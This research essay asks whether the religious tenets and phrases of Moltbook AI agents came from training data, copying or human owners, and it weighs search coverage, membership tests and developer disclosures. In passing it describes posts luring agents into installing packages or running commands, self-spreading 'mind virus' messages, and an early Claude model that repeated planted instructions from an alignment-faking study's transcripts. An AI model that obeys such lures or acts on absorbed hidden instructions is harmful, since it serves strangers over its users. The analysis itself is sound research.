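The test can't show that a person wrote any particular post. *Form Without Function* (2026) applied a similar measure to 100 of the most active accounts and found 99 irregular, although most were obviously automated. One had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. The study also counted comments, which tend to come in bursts, but it still shows that a script's timing can look as irregular as a person's.

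*The Moltbook Illusion* also used a shutdown of the site as a test. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January, and owners had to log their agents in again afterwards. Crustafarianism's share of posts fell from 0.51% before the shutdown to 0.18% after. The study takes this as a sign that the religion needed human effort, but a joke losing its novelty would produce the same fall. The study is also inconsistent about the shutdown. It gives the length as 44 hours, but its start and end times are almost 68 hours apart. It says in one place that human-run agents returned first and in another that autonomous ones did.

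The evidence is stronger that people could write as agents whenever they liked. According to *The Moltbook Illusion*, the news site 404 Media found that the exposed database let anyone post as any agent, and the security firm Wiz counted about 17,000 human accounts behind the claimed 1.5 million agents. *When Agents Talk* (2026) describes owners who shape their agents through configuration files and people who post with scripts. Two spam campaigns on 31 January took place before Moltbook began checking whether accounts belonged to agents. The same study lists a post, which it classed as a security risk, that invited agents to become citizens of a supposed government called "MoltGov" by installing a package. The church also recruited agents by asking them to run a command.

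Some wording came from the platform. Willison shows that owners could sign an agent up by telling it to read Moltbook's SKILL.md and follow the instructions. The file's suggested topics included "share something you helped your human with today". *The Moltbook Illusion* attributes the phrase "my human" to this file. The phrase appeared in 17.2% of content before the shutdown and 4.4% after. A search of pretraining data would also find "my human", probably in jokes written in the voice of a pet, but the instruction file is the simpler explanation for its popularity among agents.

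Owners' private instructions are much harder to obtain. Lai and colleagues selected 100 agents with identifiable owners and completed interviews with 11 of the owners. Owners of the more varied agents supplied a wider range of material and changed it when the output became repetitive, so an agent's current files may not show what its owner supplied earlier.

Some agents seem to have written about these themes without a person doing the writing. Ronin, an agent in Lewis's study, posted "Every summary is a funeral" on 30 January, a day after the church opened. Like Crustafarianism, the post describes memory compression as a kind of death. Ronin might have read the church's posts, but any agent that has to shorten its own memory file has a reason to write about this.

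### Separating copied words from learned ones

Archives of posts can show how much agents copy if they also show what each agent could see before it wrote. Moltbook archives rarely do, but the record of a public wiki that AI agents used in June 2026 does. Each agent worked for an hour or two, kept no memory afterwards, and left notes for others. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, studied 17 cases in which agents had two ways to write the same thing, such as "R4" or "#4" for the fourth round of a task. They modelled the choice like this:

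```
P(A) = μA + (1 − μA − μB) × ρ
```

P(A) is the probability that an agent writes form A, and ρ is A's share of the uses already on the page. If neither form is there, ρ is A's share of the last 30 uses elsewhere on the wiki. On a page that contains only form B, ρ is 0 and the formula reduces to μA, so μA is how often agents write A on such a page. Likewise, μB is how often they write B on a page that contains only A. The researchers call these two numbers floors.

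Equivalently, an agent follows its own habit with probability μA + μB and otherwise copies a randomly chosen use from the page. For example, agents that saw only "confirmed" still wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. If agents that saw only "CONFIRMED" also wrote "confirmed" 14% of the time, and a quarter of the uses on a page were in capitals, the probability of an agent writing capitals would be 0.14 + 0.72 × 0.25, or 32%.

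| Kind of wording | Example | Average of μA + μB | Share left to copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki (2 cases) | "task clock" or "scaffold" | 0.09 | 0.91 |
| Near-synonyms (7 cases) | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Typing habits (8 cases) | "1,234" or "1234" | 0.28 | 0.72 |

An agent is very unlikely to write a newly invented name it hasn't seen, so the floors for coined names are close to zero. The floors for the other two kinds are higher because the models already knew both forms from training. When agents keep producing a form that nobody near them has used, they must have got it from somewhere other than the text in front of them.

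The difference between near-synonyms and typing habits is less certain because, in a direct test on each agent's first use, near-synonyms depended slightly less on the page than typing habits did, the reverse of the order in the table. The average for coined names comes from only two cases. The researchers also had to infer what the agents could see, because the wiki didn't log which pages they read. Where the page and the rest of the wiki favoured different forms, agents followed the page in 72% of 348 cases.

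A researcher could apply the method to creeds by collecting all Moltbook threads that mention a mutable soul or a mutable shell and recording which version was already in the thread when each agent replied. If agents often wrote "the soul is mutable" in threads that contained only "shell", the phrase would have a high floor. Training could explain this, but so could having the creed in SOUL.md. The floor includes every influence from outside the thread, so the researcher would have to exclude church members and check the shared instruction files before drawing conclusions about training.

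The wiki results don't necessarily conflict with the finding by Li, Li and Zhou that contact between Moltbook agents hardly changed their posts, because the two studies measured different things. An agent can copy the spelling of a word from the page while its general subject and style stay the same. Agents on the wiki also had a reason to use shared terms, because others needed to understand their notes.

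Agents also copied parts of usernames. The 1,201 names in the study contained 4,128 pieces, such as "Agent" and "Scout", but only 256 different ones. De Marzo and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a model in which each new agent copied 93% of its pieces from recent names and invented the rest, with no preference for any piece. The most common piece appeared 477 times in the model and 432 times in the real data. A title such as "Prophet" could also become common just because it was visible early, so its frequency would not show that training had made it especially likely.

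### The vocabulary of the "mind viruses"

Words such as "resonance" and "echoes" recurred in the self-spreading messages of Papadopoulos and colleagues. The evolutionary procedure may have selected these words because they helped messages spread, or Kimi K2.5, the model that wrote the messages, may already have favoured them.

To find out, the team asked Kimi K2.5 for new messages without any selection. They did this with the original prompt and again with a reworded one that avoided terms likely to suggest the themes. For example, they renamed SOUL.md and removed the statement that agents' context would be wiped. Another model then checked which themes each message contained:

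| Theme | Reworded prompt | Original prompt | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness and persistence | 53% | 96% | 99% |
| Resonance, echoes and mirrors | 23% | 29% | 22% |
| Agents as "nodes" to be aligned | 85% | 86% | 79% |

Selection made little difference to these themes, so Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that they come largely from the generating model. The other models tested produced similar themes, except for Llama 3.3. Messages rewritten without the themes generally spread somewhat less well, particularly the harmful ones. The researchers suggest that models associate this language with spreading ideas, but the researchers don't know why.

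The table also shows that talk of consciousness and persistence fell from 96% to 53% when the prompt was reworded, while the resonance vocabulary hardly changed. Crustafarianism is mostly about memory and persistence, and its founder ran on software that had a SOUL.md file and regularly lost context, so this theme may come largely from that setup. Words such as "resonance" are more likely to come from training, so two agents that both use them need not have copied each other.

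### Goblins from post-training

These experiments can't show whether the vocabulary came from pretraining or post-training. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives the clearest example of a verbal habit that came from post-training. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. Later models used the words even more, mostly in metaphors.

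OpenAI first split the answers by the personality that users had selected. The "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of those goblin mentions, so its answers mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other answers did. The parts of its prompt that OpenAI published include an instruction to use playful language but don't mention goblins.

OpenAI then compared answers to the same task with and without the creature words, and found that the reward used to train this personality tended to favour the answers with them in 76.2% of the datasets. As mentions of goblins became more common in training samples with the Nerdy prompt, they increased by nearly the same proportion in samples without it. OpenAI attributes this spread to later training, which reused some of the model's own answers as examples and so strengthened the habit. A search of these examples for GPT-5.5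 found many with "goblin" and "gremlin", and led to other overused creatures, including raccoons and pigeons.

A search of pretraining data would have found many mentions of goblins in folklore and fantasy, but these would not explain why the word became so common after GPT-5.1. A slogan such as "Memory is Sacred" could have a similar history. Its words are old, but post-training might have rewarded solemn statements about memory or included many answers with such statements.

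For Ai2's open models, exact search can partly test whether a phrase came from later training. Infini-gram's OLMo-mix-1124 index covers only pretraining data, while its index for OLMo 2 13B Instruct also includes data added later. Subtracting a phrase's count in the first index from its count in the second gives a rough idea of how often it appears in the later data. A phrase that is rare in pretraining but common in the later data would be a good candidate for a post-training habit. The subtraction would still miss the effect of a reward, which leaves no text to search. OpenAI found the reward behind the goblins only by comparing the scores of answers with and without the words.

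## What does a missing precedent show when the training set is closed?

Anyone can compare infini-gram's two indexes for an Ai2 model, but most agents run on models whose developers have not published the training data. These include the Claude, Grok, Gemini and GPT models used in Emergence AI's towns, and Kimi K2.5, which wrote the "mind viruses". When a search of an open corpus finds no precedent for a tenet, there may be none, or it may be in text that only the developer can search.

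### What developers disclose

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 questions about their main models. Twenty of the questions concern training data, for example what the five largest sources of each kind of data are and whether any third party has direct access to it. The average score was 40.69, down from 58 in 2024, and training data was one of the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Part of the fall may come from changes to the questions and the list of companies, but some companies had also stopped publishing information they used to disclose.

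A model that anyone can download usually comes without its training data. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba publish the weights of their main models, yet the three averaged only 30 in the index. IBM also publishes weights and scored 95, so a company can document its models far better than those three do.

The scores describe models from 2025, and many of the agents active in 2026 probably ran on newer ones. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) covers models including Claude 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and Grok 3. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Google, filed their own reports. For the other six, including Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, the index team compiled the reports from public information.

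Even a fairly detailed disclosure can contain little about the training data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 lists public web information up to March 2025, non-public data from third parties, text from contractors and data-labelling services, conversations from users who had agreed to their use, and data that Anthropic generated itself, but it doesn't give the names or sizes of any datasets. OpenAI disclosed no more about its data that year. The only two points it earned in the index that Anthropic missed were for its bug bounty and its policy on keeping users' data.

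The description has since become shorter. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, lists public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models. It doesn't mention users' conversations or contractors. Anthropic may have left them out, or "private datasets" may cover them. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* criticised Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contaminated training data.

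### What an open corpus lacks

The open corpora consist mostly of web pages, and several are mainly in English. Developers also use text that no public crawl can reach. According to Wan and colleagues, developers have licensed material from news publishers and online platforms under contracts that outsiders know little about. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a lawsuit over pirated books.

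| Text that an open corpus may lack | What a search for a creed could miss |
|---|---|
| Books, licensed or otherwise | Theology, fantasy and science fiction that is available only in print or for sale |
| Private data, including users' conversations | Invented religions from role-play with a chatbot |
| Synthetic text | Creeds that another model wrote and nobody published |
| Recent crawls | Pages newer than July 2025, including the agents' own posts |
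| Other languages | "La memoria es sagrada", the Spanish for "Memory is sacred" |

A model can carry an idea from one language to another, so the tenet's source may not be in English. Common Crawl includes pages in many languages, but a researcher has to translate the tenet before searching them. If a developer trained a model on synthetic text from an older model, the tenet's human source may be in the older model's data, which may also be closed.

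For agents that posted in early 2026, the missing recent pages matter less. The web data ends in May 2025 for both Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic's *System Card*, 2025) and Opus 4.6 (Anthropic's *System Card*, 2026). The newest searchable crawl is from July 2025, so a page that appears only in the June or July crawl needs other evidence that it existed by May. For Fable 5.1, the newest searchable crawl is 11 months older than the model's June 2026 knowledge cutoff.

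An open corpus can also contain text that a closed model was never trained on. Anthropic removes duplicates from its data and filters it with classifiers, and its crawler skips sites whose owners ask it not to crawl them.

### What a failed search does to the odds

Three numbers determine how much a researcher can learn from finding nothing:

- p is the chance, before the search, that the model's real training set contains a precedent.
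- c is coverage, the chance that a precedent in the real training set is also in the corpus searched.
- r is recall, the chance that the search method finds a precedent that is in that corpus.

A precedent turns up only if it exists, is in the corpus and does not escape the search, so the chance of success is p × c × r. A search can fail because there is no precedent, which has a chance of 1 − p, or because there is one and the search misses it, which has a chance of p × (1 − cr). The chance that a precedent exists despite the failure is the second of these divided by the total:

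```
chance of a precedent after a failed search = p(1 − cr) ÷ (1 − pcr)
```

The table applies the formula to 1,000 tenets, of which 800 have a precedent in the real training set. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| | Closed model | Open model |
|---|---|---|
| Prior chance of a precedent (p) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Coverage (c) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Recall (r) | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Precedents found | 240 | 720 |
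| Precedents missed | 560 | 80 |
| Tenets with no precedent | 200 | 200 |
| Chance of a precedent after a failed search | 560 ÷ 760 ≈ 0.74 | 80 ÷ 280 ≈ 0.29 |

For the closed model, the failed search lowers the chance of a precedent only from 80% to 74%, so calling the tenet original would be a mistake. For the open model, the chance falls to 29%, so the tenet is more likely than not original, but this is still far from proof.

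The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because a failed search multiplies the odds that a precedent exists by (1 − cr). In the example, the odds before the search are 4 to 1. They fall to 2.8 to 1 for the closed model (4 × 0.7) and 0.4 to 1 for the open model (4 × 0.1). Coverage therefore limits what a better search tool can achieve. With c at 0.5, even perfect recall would only halve the odds to 2 to 1, leaving a 67% chance that the precedent exists.

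The result also depends heavily on p:

| Prior chance of a precedent | After a failed search, closed model | After a failed search, open model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.66 |

A short, natural phrase such as "memory is sacred" should have a p close to 1, since it would appear many times by chance in a large corpus. If a search for it found nothing, the query would be the first thing to suspect. For "the congregation is the cache", p is much lower, so finding nothing in a model's full training data would be good evidence that the wording is new.

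### Assumptions behind the formula

The formula assumes that the search returns no false hits, which are coincidental matches or matches from pages the developer left out of the training set. False hits weaken the evidence from a successful search, but they don't change the evidence from a failed one if they are equally likely whether or not a real precedent exists.

The calculation also assumes that coverage and recall are independent, which is probably false. Obscure or foreign-language texts are both less likely to be in an open corpus and harder to find there. Suppose that, of the 800 precedents, 400 are well-known English texts with a coverage of 0.9 and a recall of 0.9, and 400 are obscure texts with a coverage of 0.1 and a recall of 0.3. The averages are still 0.5 and 0.6, but the search finds 336 precedents instead of 240. The chance that a precedent exists after a failed search is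 464 ÷ 664, or 70%, instead of 74%.

A failed search lowers the chance of a well-known English precedent much more, from 40% to about 11%, even though the training set is closed. This is because only 76 of the 464 missed precedents are well-known English texts. A researcher can therefore often defend the claim that a well-known English source is unlikely, even when they can't show that no source exists.

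Recall is easier to estimate than coverage. A researcher can take sentences from the corpus, have someone reword them, and count how many the search finds. Yoneda and colleagues did this with heavily reworded sentences, but in only 10,000 documents. Recall is probably lower when texts share only an idea or a structure. A second search method increases recall only if it finds texts that the first one misses, and it doesn't affect coverage.

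Nobody outside the company can sample a closed training set, so outsiders have to guess how much of it an open corpus covers. One rough method is to collect passages that the closed model can recite, such as verses or lines from novels, and count how many are in the open corpus. This probably overestimates coverage, because models recite mainly texts that appeared many times in training, and those texts are likely to be in every corpus.

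### Using other models' writing as a stand-in

Lu and colleagues had the coverage problem with GPT-4, which was also trained on private data, so they compared its text with other models' output instead of RedPajama. They built this substitute corpus by having three open-weight models, Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mixtral 7B, continue each of 150,000 random RedPajama sentences into a document.

To test whether a phrase is typical of language models, a researcher could have several models with training cutoffs before January 2026 write thousands of creeds. If "Memory is Sacred" appeared in many of them, the agents' version would need no special explanation. If it appeared in none, the result would be hard to interpret, because the agents' model may have been trained on different data or the prompt may have been too different from an agent's usual context.

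Their study also shows how a search with low recall makes models look more original. The program first looked for an exact match with infini-gram. If it found none, it looked for close rewordings in the documents that BM25 ranked as most similar, using Word Mover's Distance, which measures how far apart the word vectors of two phrases are. Counting reworded matches as well as exact ones nearly doubled the gap between human novels and the models' text, from 52.2% to 102.5%, so much of the models' apparent novelty was in the wording.

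The matches for models' text were also concentrated in fewer documents. Lu and colleagues looked for the 50 documents that covered the most words in each text, counting matches of at least five words. These documents left 32.8% of the words unmatched in models' texts and 56.6% in human texts. If a closed training set contains a few such documents that the open corpus lacks, a model's text could look much more original than it is.

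### Testing whether a model learned from a particular text

When a search finds a candidate precedent, the next question is whether the closed model was trained on it. Membership inference tests are used to estimate this from the model's behaviour. The simplest version works because training raises the probability a model gives to the texts it learns from. If the model gives a passage a much higher probability than it gives similar passages that are certainly new, the passage was probably in the training data.

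Shokri and colleagues introduced a stronger version in 2017. As *Membership Inference Attacks on Tokenizers of Large Language Models* (2025) describes it, the tester trains several "shadow" models that imitate the target, some with the text and some without it, then checks which group's outputs the target's more closely resemble. This is barely practical for a large language model because each shadow model would be expensive to train and, according to *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026), shadow data that resembles the real training data is difficult to assemble.

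These tests are effective for texts in a model's prompt and for fine-tuning data, but *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) reports "limited success against pre-trained models". One reason is that larger models train on more text and make fewer passes over each one, so each text leaves a fainter trace. Another is that a page outside the training set may share long passages with pages in it, while a lightly edited copy of a training page no longer matches the original. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) also finds that this overlap makes the signal hard to isolate.

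The human-made creed in Vostokov's *Memory Religion* would suit such a test. A researcher could compare a model's penalty on the book's numbered prophecies with its penalty on new ones in the same style. This requires the model's probabilities for text that the researcher supplies, which anyone can compute for models with public weights, such as Qwen or DeepSeek, but not for a model that returns only text.

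Suppose the test flags 60% of the texts that were in the training data and 40% of those that weren't. If the chance that the model had learned from the book was 50% beforehand, a positive result would raise it only to 60%. A short tenet would be even harder to test, because three or four words give the test very little to measure.

A membership test also needs a text to test, so it can't help when a search has found nothing. It is more promising for estimating coverage, because newer tests combine weak signals from many texts to judge whether a whole collection was in the training data. If such a test showed that a model had learned from a particular archive of religious texts, a researcher would know to search that archive.

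### Repeating the agents' work with an open model

A researcher can also avoid the closed data by having a fully open model do what the agents did. An Olmo 3 agent could receive the default SOUL.md and HEARTBEAT.md files from 29 January 2026, along with Moltbook's instruction file, and write 1,000 creeds. Coverage is then 1, because the researcher can search everything that the model learned from. There are four possible outcomes:

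| Does Olmo write the tenet? | Does its training data contain a precedent? | What this suggests about the closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | It may have learned the tenet from similar public text |
| Yes | No | It may not have needed a precedent either |
| No | Yes | The public text alone doesn't seem to be enough |
| No | No | Very little |

The second outcome would be the most interesting, because a missing precedent for the closed model would then be unsurprising.

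The result applies to the original agents only as far as the models are similar, and models can differ a lot. Some reach the "spiritual bliss" state and others mostly don't. The Olmo models are also smaller than many that agents use, so they could fail to write the tenet because they are less capable rather than because of their training data. Running a closed model under the same instructions would help, because the comparison is only useful if that model writes creeds like the prophets'.

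### What developers have found in their own data

A developer can search its own training data directly, which no substitute for that data allows. Apart from OpenAI's goblin case, the clearest published example of such a search concerns an early version of Claude Opus 4 that followed instructions nobody had given it.

In December 2024, Greenblatt and colleagues published a study that gave a Claude model a fictional scenario in which Anthropic had partnered with Jones Foods, a producer of factory-farmed chicken, along with instructions to dismiss concerns about animal welfare. Months later, according to Anthropic, the early Opus 4 sometimes wrote about Jones Foods as if the scenario were real. In one test, the prompt imitated the study's format for private reasoning, and the user asked only "How are you?" The model listed instructions to protect Jones Foods' interests, then replied politely.

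Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 transcripts it had released from the study, which had ended up in Opus 4's pretraining data. The transcripts didn't include the instructions that explained the fictional setting, so the model learned to fill them in. Anthropic didn't report retraining the model without the transcripts, but the invented company and the unusual format make a coincidence very unlikely.

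Even a perfect search of an older corpus such as RedPajama or the Pile would not have found the scenario, because both predate the study. An outsider who ran that search could have wrongly concluded that the model had made the scenario up. Word searches are also limited in this case because the transcripts' influence extended to instructions they didn't contain.

As a remedy, Anthropic trained the model on prompts from the study, paired with answers based on the behaviour of Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model that the transcripts had not influenced. This removed most, but not all, of the behaviour. Anthropic also began adding canary strings to the transcripts it publishes. These are distinctive runs of characters that let developers recognise a document and exclude it from training.

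The scenario reappeared in an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that this model occasionally mentioned the Jones Foods instructions, but judged them unethical and refused to follow them. The final version no longer mentioned them in the same test. To check whether it still recognised the scenario, Anthropic used an "activation oracle", a copy of the model trained to describe another version's internal activations in words. The descriptions still referred to Jones Foods, and often to December 2024, the month of the study. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had learned about the study itself, whereas the Claude 4 models had picked up its fictional scenario from the transcripts.

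Moltbook could have a similar effect on later models. Its archives contain agents' posts without the SOUL.md files and owners' instructions behind them, just as the transcripts lacked their setting. The scale is comparable, since agents published almost as many posts in the site's first nine days alone. A model that learned from these posts might write as a member of the Church of Molt without being told to. But the effect may be weaker because Moltbook's posts are far more varied than the transcripts. Researchers who publish archives of the posts could add canary strings to make them easier to exclude from training data.

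The "attribution graphs" in the Opus 4.6 system card trace an output to earlier steps inside the model, not to training texts, although terms like this can give the impression that developers routinely trace outputs to their sources. In one case, a tool returned 492 for a mathematics problem, but the model reported 491, which was correct. The graph showed that the model had already worked out the answer while reading the question. A graph for "The Heartbeat is Prayer" might show which internal concepts led to the word "prayer", but not which training pages the model learned the connection from.

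Developers can also be wrong about their own data. Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-1 test, and first reported that it had used only those in the public training set. In a correction dated 24 November 2025, it said it had used a reshuffled mixture of the public training and test sets. The reported scores were unaffected because they came from a separate set that it had not trained on.

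If a developer reported that a tenet had no precedent in its data, readers would need to know several things to judge the search: the exact queries, the search methods and their estimated recall, and whether the search covered post-training data and text that the filters had removed. Alternatively, the developer could let a trusted third party run the queries, or offer a service like infini-gram that returns only counts. Either search would cover nearly all the data, and the publishers' texts would stay private.
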